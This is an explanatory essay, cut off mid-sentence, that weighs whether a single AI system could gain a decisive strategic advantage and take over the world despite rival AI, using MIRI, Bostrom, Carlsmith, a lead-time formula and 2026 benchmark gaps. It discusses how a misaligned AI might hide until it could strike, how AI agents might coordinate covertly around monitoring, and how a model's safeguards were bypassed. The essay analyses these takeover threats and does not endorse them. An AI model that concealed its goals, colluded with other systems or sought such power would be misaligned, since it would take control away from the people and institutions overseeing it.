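# Could one AI system take over the world while others have advanced AI too? How to judge the decisive-advantage scenario

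## The claim and the four questions that decide it

The decisive-advantage scenario is the claim that a single AI system, soon after passing some threshold of ability, could overpower all of humanity, even though other companies and states are building strong AI of their own. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Some people who take the claim seriously fear a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Others have in mind a state that builds such a system first and controls it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of such a victory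 could set off an arms race, so the claim may have consequences even if it is false.

### The scenario as its proponents state it

The standard current statement of the claim is *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Berkeley organisation that has studied the subject for two decades and now calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. *The Problem* starts from the observation that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can often give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

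The next step is a feedback loop. AI already helps people write software faster, including the software used in AI research. As AI does more of that research, each improvement helps the next one come sooner, so progress accelerates in what is called an intelligence explosion. MIRI expects this to result in artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

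As a lower bound on the power this would bring, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking. MIRI grants that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. But it expects a superintelligence to avoid much of the delay, for instance through careful simulation, or by building very small machines and engineered microbes that can be tested quickly. MIRI argues that such a system would beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one, and that it would "very quickly accumulate a decisive strategic advantage over humans". MIRI expects it to stay hidden or make itself indispensable until it could strike decisively.

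The last two words of that quotation show that MIRI is comparing a superintelligence with people. Rival AI comes in mainly as something people might still build, which would give the first system a reason to remove them. To conclude that the system would also be far ahead of humans who have nearly equal AI on their side, one needs a further premise about timing, that nobody else has its equal when it acts. That premise is easy to believe if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, but much harder to believe if that takes years.

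Critics pressed this point in the discussion under *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong. One objected to MIRI's claim that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The critic thought this was false for chess, coding and most other examples, and that the cases where it holds, such as Go, are atypical. A defender of the text conceded the exaggeration and suggested "within just a handful of years" instead. The critic replied that wildly superhuman systems would then arrive in a world where human-level AI had already been at work for years, including in computer security. One estimate from the critics' side was that a three-year window would make takeover about three times less likely. That figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, but it shows how much the scenario depends on speed.

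### Where the idea comes from

The feedback loop is the oldest part of the claim. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good's argument concerns how capable machines might become, and does not establish that one machine would end up without rivals.

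Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now MIRI, debated that in 2008. Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected a very fast one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to build better tools, again and again, and emerges once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the exchange, is Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding a few years after the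 demonstration and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a single self-improving mind would be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that the loop in Engelbart's case was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its own next improvement, and by that measure he put the emergence of human brains in a different class from Engelbart's laboratory. Hanson listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor outruns the rest, such as how much information leaks and how much past success helps a competitor win again. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added others, including that an AI which takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet may then defend them against other AIs. They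 disagreed about how strong each factor would be in the case of AI, a question that evidence can inform.

Most people now meet the argument in the form Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave it. In Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive advantage if it is far enough ahead of the others, and a faster takeoff widens the gap. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers now tend to call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. This causes confusion because Bostrom used a different scale. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier part of the same guide, he called a takeoff "moderate" if it lasts months or years and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries.

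A faster takeoff should give the leader a larger advantage. Suppose two projects advance at the same pace, one of them six months behind. If takeoff lasts two years, the follower is eighteen months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the follower starts, so a superintelligence faces a rival at about human level. Bostrom added that even if the takeoffs overlap, a project that started just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, if progress keeps accelerating.

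Grace published her summary alongside an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, who pointed out that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, partly because an inventor gains more by selling them than by hoarding them. Even with a technical edge, a small group does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the edge is enormous. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a ten-thousand-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI would be an unusual technology. The main explanation is an abrupt jump in ability, but *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a decisive advantage could arise without one.

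### What the advantage is an advantage over

EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that world domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to threaten destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from attack afterwards. The entry also stresses that the notion is relative. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to conquer anything today.

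The same is true of AI, which affects how to understand the "threshold" in the scenario. A capability threshold is a level of ability past which a system's power over the world is supposed to rise sharply, such as the level at which it does AI research better than people do. Bostrom's "crossover" is a related point, past which the AI itself contributes most of what drives its further improvement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that there may be no single step that confers dominance. On an invented scale, a system at level 30 might dominate a world where the next-best AI is at level 15, but be unable to dominate one where rivals are only slightly behind. If so, passing a threshold matters only insofar as it lets the leader get well ahead of its rivals.

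Bostrom's other term, "singleton", describes what might follow a decisive advantage. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and a singleton may allow great variety beneath it. A large technological lead could produce one, because the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. States could also form one by agreement, without anyone overpowering the others. Evidence that the world will unite under one authority is therefore not by itself evidence for the decisive-advantage scenario.

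### One agent or many

The phrase "AI could take over" can refer to several situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four of them by how many AI agents a takeover requires and whether those agents have to cooperate.

| Type of advantage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the help of other AI agents | One company's model disables every army and every rival AI |
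| Coordinated | Several agents could take over if they acted together, and they could manage to do so | Systems that guard networks and run weapons for different owners strike a secret bargain |
| Short-term correlated | If many agents sought power within a short period, even with no agreement between them, nearly all people would lose theirs | A war breaks out, and within days agents in several countries each seize computers for their own ends |
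| Long-term correlated | The same, but with the attempts spread over a long period | An agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms; another does so elsewhere six months later, and people contain neither |

The decisive-advantage scenario is the unilateral type, which depends on how powerful one system is relative to the rest of the world, including other AI. Carlsmith thinks people can avoid this type by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system, and that they should work towards doing so. He is more worried about the coordinated type, because once AI is far above human level, the most plausible defence against one dangerous agent is a set of other capable agents, which together may be strong enough to take over. They would still need to coordinate, and people might prevent that, e.g. by monitoring their communication channels.

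So an argument against the unilateral scenario doesn't by itself show that AI is safe. Yudkowsky made a related point on LessWrong with a comparison to dragons. A city that raises a hundred dragons with different owners, maturing slowly and at different rates, still has to hope that what it learned from the small ones holds for the large ones. This is a fair warning about dangerous AI in general, but it doesn't show that one dragon could defeat the other ninety-nine, as the unilateral claim requires.

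Counting agents is complicated because a developer can run very many copies of the same model. Carlsmith's rough rule is to treat instances as one agent if they share a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. This includes copies of one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that pursue the same ends, updated versions that keep those ends, and new models that the old ones trained to share them. Models from different companies are separate agents even if their goals happen to be alike. Copies of the same model also count as separate agents if each one cares only about what happens to itself. Carlsmith compares them to human clones, who would be rivals if they were selfish but could act as one if they all wanted the same thing for the world.

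Selling a model can also divide it into separate systems. Grace observes that the instances of an AI might together outdo the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different parties control them. A developer might sell versions to a bank, a ministry and a competitor, each adjusted to its buyer's purposes. If those versions really serve their buyers, they are many systems, however similar they are internally. If they only appear to serve their buyers and still share a misaligned goal after the adjustments, they are a single system already operating inside the organisations that ought to resist it. The number of AI companies or products is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent systems.

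### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom separated the question of whether a project would obtain a decisive advantage from whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. He thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use it to form one. MIRI similarly argues separately that a misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to remove humanity and that it would be able to.

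The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability to halt everyone else's progress and a plausible political will to do so. It argues that a pathogen that killed 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group but would hardly be decisive for a democracy, since no democracy would release it. This definition is sensible for states but a mistake for AI systems, because it makes a system's power depend on its motives, which are the most disputed matter. Someone who expected a system to be benign would have to conclude that it had no advantage, even if it could do everything an equally capable hostile system could. Ability also determines when safety starts to depend on motives, because people can survive being wrong about a system's motives as long as the rest of the world could defeat it.

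The ability to take over also comes in degrees. Each new model may have a better chance of succeeding than the one before, with no particular day on which one of them "gets" the advantage.

### The four questions

With motives set aside, the claim breaks up into four questions, each of which supposes a yes to the ones above it:

1. Is one developer ahead when its system passes the threshold?
2. Does the lead become large enough?
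3. Can the system turn the lead into physical power?
4. Do rival systems and governments fail to stop it in time?

Somebody is nearly always ahead, so we need to measure the size of the lead, either in time or in capability. The lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the lead in capability is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. A six-month lead may be a small lead in capability when progress is slow and a huge one during an intelligence explosion. People who confuse the two measures can therefore disagree completely about the same facts.

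Whether the lead then grows depends on whether the feedback loop increases it faster than diffusion reduces it. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's advances to others by publication, sale, imitation, leaks or theft. The lead has to be "large enough" relative to the followers as they will be by then, with whatever AI they have, not relative to the world before AI.

Physical power needs its own question because an AI system begins as software in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. To dominate the world, it would have to control or neutralise armed forces, some of which have a second-strike capability, meaning they can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of their own. Superior intelligence would not be enough without a method for neutralising those forces, including their submarines at sea.

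Opponents can try to stop the system before it attacks. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states will consider sabotage and military strikes if they fear that a rival's AI is about to subdue them. Sabotage deterrence builds on that fear and tries to prevent a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the bidder's AI projects. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

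Part of this can be written as a formula. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask when the first powerful, power-seeking AI would end up alone. They use three lengths of time: the lag *L* between the first system and the second, the time *A* that the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and the time *D* that the second needs to prepare a defence. The defender begins *L* later than the attacker and is ready after a further *D*. The first system therefore wins if

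*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose the lag is about sixty days, the attack takes six days and the defence takes three. The attack then takes far less time than the lag and defence combined (63 days), and with modest uncertainty about each number, a single winner is almost certain in the model. If the lag is instead fifteen days and the attack takes thirty, with the same three-day defence, the attack takes longer than the combined 18 days, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. A long lead therefore helps little if preparing the attack takes even longer, but an attacker that can prepare faster than its rivals can defend themselves needs almost no lead to win.

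The length of takeoff drops out of the formula because the model gives both systems equal time to go through it. This can be reconciled with Bostrom's view that speed is central, because the model takes the attack and defence times as given, and a leader that gains more ability during its lag would probably shorten the attack time and lengthen the defence time. The formula also assumes that the first system knows it is first and that a finished defence holds. It leaves out people, including governments, who might detect and disable a dangerous system. The result also depends on *A*, the time an attack would take, and there is no historical record from which to estimate it.

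## Measuring how far ahead the leading developer is

An analyst can measure a lead in time by scoring all models on one scale of general ability and counting the months between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it. The scale has to be broad, because a company can lead in mathematics and trail in computer security. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of different models, so it can compare a model from 2023 with a current one even when no single test suits both. The units are arbitrary and were set by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

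Because the follower has not yet reached the leader's current score, analysts estimate the present lead by looking up when the leader passed the follower's best score. The time since then equals the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current score only if both advance at the same pace. If the leader is pulling away, the follower will need longer.

### A worked example

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 points on a cybersecurity-only version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, has 162, so the best closed models passed 160 in March or April. Epoch published the comparison in mid-October and put the gap at six to seven months.

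But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Measured from release to release, the gap is only four to five months, which is the time Z.ai took to catch up. Measuring from the leading model's release to today gives the age of the best ability that anyone can download, and that number grows every day until a better open model comes out. Both counts are correct, but people who quote a gap rarely say which one they mean.

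Scores also rise in jumps as new models are released, so a follower's score seldom exactly matches that of one of the leader's earlier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three ways to handle this: match the follower to the leader's model that scores just above it, match it to the one just below, or fit smooth lines through both sets of scores and compare the lines. Fitting lines is usually best, though it hides real jumps.

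Where there is no earlier model to match, a lead in points can be converted into months using the rate at which top scores rise. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress.

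The error on such a figure can be as large as the figure itself. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran from 142.6 to 147.3, a range equal to four months of progress. Epoch now also gives the odds that one model is better than another, which is more useful when scores are close. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both score 169, but Epoch gives Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable.

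### The gaps in late 2026

The top companies are close together. In October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which put it about two and a half months behind at the usual pace of progress. Fable 5.2 moved ahead in November, but the other companies soon had newer models close behind it. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that in early December Fable 5.2 had 65 points on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each.

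Long leads have been rare. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is wider. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months, or 8 points, for the first part of 2026, although at 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. A likely reason for the mismatch is that an open model can match a closed model that is four months old, while a much stronger closed model has come out in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already scored 60. Judging a lead therefore requires both the lag in months and the gap in points.

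Most of the newer figures concern cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for a takeover that begins inside computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind, measured between release dates, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held" since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October and opened for download in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months in a different skill, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

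The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese developers is largely the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In spring 2026, tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then China's leading model, about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months as US chip restrictions and a crackdown on copying take effect.

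Developers' own estimates of how far behind they are tend to be lower. DeepSeek put its V4 model "3 to 6 months" behind the leading models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*.

### Why public gaps can mislead

Some headlines suggest that the US and China are almost level. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent" in October. A percentage like this is a poor guide to how far ahead in time the leader is. It can also be a poor guide to ability, because very different models get similar marks near the top of a test. If one model gets 98 per cent of an exam right and another gets 95, the scores are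 three points apart, but the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the measured lead depends on the choice of test. The scores are percentages, and both American models date from April.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
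| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 does about half as well as the American models on PortBench. This is probably the fairest of the software tests, because CAISI wrote it and never published it, so no developer could train on it. The first two rows alone would make the race look tied.

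A single average can also hide a complete failure at the hardest step. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that when the two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2. But in 41 attempts it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

Developers of open models may also tune them more heavily to well-known benchmarks, which Epoch thinks could make the gap between open and closed models look too small. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would give nearly eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek. Private tests can also make the gap look too large, because the people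 who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

The ranking can change when the tests get harder. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on the old version, is now twelfth with 47 points. Some of that fall must come from stronger models released in the meantime, but it trails Fable 5.2 by 18 points, which makes it hard to argue that the two models are equally capable.

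Models differ more in real work than in index scores. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning experiments. None reliably met its standards. The best closed models did well on clearly specified tasks such as coding, while open models struggled even with those. So a follower can be a few months behind on an index and still be unable to do a job the leader does well.

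The follower has an advantage on price. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower could therefore make about seventy attempts for the price of one by the leader. The extra attempts help only with tasks the weaker model sometimes completes.

The largest uncertainty is about models the public has never seen. The news site Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Even models outsiders can study do not always reach everyone at once. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams in April, and Google let partners use Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the general release.

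Rivals also have unreleased models, so the leader's real lead is longer than its public lead only if it holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose the follower's public models are three months behind, the leader waits six months before a release and the follower waits one. The real lead is then 3 + (6 − 1) = 8 months. If instead the follower waits six months and the leader one, the follower is two months ahead. No published index can distinguish these cases, and a company that kept its best system for its own research would look from outside like one that had stalled.

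### How a lead leaks away

A rival can learn a lot from what the leader publishes, and sometimes from just knowing that something works. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. By the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It had published both the model and an account of how it was made, so anyone could build on them.

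Employees also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor. An engineer who changes jobs knows which expensive experiments failed, which may save the new employer months. These moves probably do more to keep American companies level with each other than to help Chinese ones.

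A third channel is distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Distillation requires access to the model, so a company can slow it by policing accounts. A leader that does not release its model at all can stop it, which closes off one of the main ways others have kept up.

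Capabilities can spread quickly even without theft. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

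Stealing the model file would give a rival the leader's current model at once, but the rival would still need chips to run it. By Epoch's count, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so a Chinese thief could run fewer copies and would find it harder to train a successor. The stolen model would also soon be out of date if the leader kept improving its own models.

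A stolen copy of a misaligned system quite possibly has the same goals as the original, and would then count as the same agent by Carlsmith's rule. In that case, the theft would end the developer's lead without giving the system an independent rival.

How well could a company resist a state that wanted its model? The usual yardstick comes from RAND, an American research institute, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

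1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who take an easy opportunity;
3. criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies;
5. operations to which those agencies give top priority.

A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would presumably mount the kind of attack that level 5 protection is meant to stop. RAND thought that defending against such an attack would take years of work and probably help from national security agencies. Anthropic's published standard from 2025 was meant to stop most non-state attackers. It expressly excluded states that target the company with new methods or recruited insiders, which places it at about level 3 at best. Companies have reasons to keep the details of later improvements secret. Until there is evidence of level 5 protection somewhere, it is safer to assume that a major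 state could steal a leading model if it tried hard enough, though perhaps not quickly or unnoticed.

### What to conclude about the present lead

Among released models, the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its nearest American rival and roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese and open-weight models, with a larger lead on the hardest tasks. The lead over the American rival matters more for the decisive-advantage scenario, which assumes that nobody else has a comparable system, because a single comparable rival would make that assumption false. Ajeya Cotra also writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other over the last couple of years, but she warns that AI could come to advance much further in the same few months.

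This estimate should change if outside evaluators with access to unreleased models found that one company's internal system was far more capable than the others'. A company that stayed first on hard, unpublished tests for more than six months would also break the pattern that has held since GPT-4. So would a new ability that no rival could reproduce within a year, since the cyber skills of April 2026 took about five months to reach a model that anyone can download. In the other direction, if a state with enough chips to run a leading model was confirmed to have stolen one, the lead over that state would shrink to almost nothing, regardless of earlier index results.

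## Working out whether the lead grows or shrinks

A lead of a few months matters much more if it widens once AI does most AI research. Judging whether it will widen requires distinguishing the lead in time from the lead in capability. One defender of the scenario confused the two and later corrected himself, and this section starts with his correction.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

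In 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff does not rule out a decisive advantage. He accepted Christiano's view that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more. He believed that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the industrial age. A lead of three years should give the same superiority if progress is ten times faster, or about four months if it is a hundred times faster, and technology projects sometimes get that far ahead.

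Kokotajlo built a small model to show that a leading project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. The usual objection had been that it would have to. In the model, several projects discover ideas, and each decides whether to publish an idea or hoard it. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secret ones and the runner-up has 50. The leader can then use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,050. The other projects together may discover far more than the leader does, but they also keep secrets from one another, so none of them has more ideas to work with than the leader. If having more ideas helps a project discover new ones, the leader's hoard also grows faster than the runner-up's.

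This only works if the leader can keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they wouldn't become ten to a hundred times more common just because research sped up. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. On funding, he pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year and was funded by its parent company. He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive, and a one-year lead shrinking to six months but still being long enough.

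Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower, and the follower gains 100 a year, the follower is three years behind. If the follower's pace then rises to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 more ideas than the follower.

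He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. That is what happens if all projects hoard all their ideas. If the leader instead makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the second car is soon moving so fast that it covers that distance in a fraction of a second.

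A general speed-up tends to shrink a lead measured in time, and shrinks it most when the leader produces little of the progress itself. Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong but did not entirely give up its conclusion. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still get a decisive advantage. The 30 per cent figure isn't based on a calculation, but the leader's share of the progress that matters is the right quantity to consider.

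A reader then asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, the growing distance between the cars is dangerous even when the gap in seconds stays fixed.

### How a fixed lead in time becomes a huge lead in capability

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, uses a simple growth curve in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He applies it to national economies, but it fits anything whose growth rate rises with its own size:

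*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the starting size, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly size raises the growth rate. Under exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year. On Davidson's curve, the growth rate is *k* times the current size, so doubling the size doubles the growth rate.

Take *k* = 1, a leader that starts at 1 and a follower that starts at 0.8. Their curves are

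leader: 1 / (1 − *t*)

follower: 0.8 / (1 − 0.8*t*) = 1 / (1.25 − *t*)

The follower's formula is the leader's with 1.25 in place of 1. It therefore reaches every level exactly 0.25 time units after the leader, from beginning to end. If the unit is a year, the lead is always three months. The ratio between them behaves quite differently:

leader ÷ follower = (1.25 − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

The ratio of leader to follower starts at 1.25. At *t* = 0.9 the leader is at 10 and the follower at about 2.9, a ratio of 3.5. At *t* = 0.99 the leader has reached 100 and the follower 3.8, a ratio of 26. Under exponential growth with equal rates, both the ratio and the lead in time would have stayed constant.

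No real system can follow this curve to the end, because it reaches infinity at *t* = 1. Growth must hit limits at some point, and the follower then catches up within its usual lag of 0.25. The leader's enormous advantage is therefore temporary, and helps only with an attack that can be completed in that time.

How much diffusion changes these figures depends on how it happens. Suppose the follower can copy everything the leader had 0.1 time units ago, through theft or by taking products apart. Its lag drops from 0.25 to 0.1, but the ratio still reaches 2 at *t* = 0.9 and 11 at *t* = 0.99. To hold the ratio at 2, the follower would have to keep shortening its copying delay, down to 0.01 at *t* = 0.99, which is less than four days if the unit is a year.

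Kokotajlo's wind has a much stronger effect. If 90 per cent of the leader's progress consists of public ideas that help the follower at once, and the follower produces the remaining tenth at the rate its own size allows, the absolute gap grows from 0.2 to about 0.5 by *t* = 0.99. The leader is at 100 by then, so the ratio between them is almost exactly 1.

| | No diffusion | Follower copies after a delay of 0.1 | 90 per cent of progress is public |
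|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the start | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ratio at *t* = 0.9 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.03 |
| Ratio at *t* = 0.99 | 26 | 11 | 1.005 |
| Lead in time at *t* = 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

When growth accelerates, copying after a fixed delay does little to limit the lead, but immediate sharing is a very strong defence. A leader that stops publishing and selling can move the world from the right-hand column towards the left. Kokotajlo's claim about leaks therefore matters more than it seems to, because if spying, job changes and product launches still happen at human speed while research speeds up enormously, the copying delay stays roughly fixed and the ratio grows.

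### The software intelligence explosion

All of this assumes that AI progress would accelerate as the curve describes. The most discussed reason to expect that is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves algorithms and training methods so quickly that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. A company can change its software in days and without its rivals seeing, whereas chip factories take years to build.

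Eth and Davidson estimated in a Forethought study that fully automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling a developer's computing power about every six months, so the doubling time would fall to one to two months. A six-month software lead, now worth one doubling, would then be worth three to six doublings, equivalent to having 8 to 64 times as many chips.

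Whether the acceleration sustains itself is a separate matter, because discoveries usually get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI could overcome this. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

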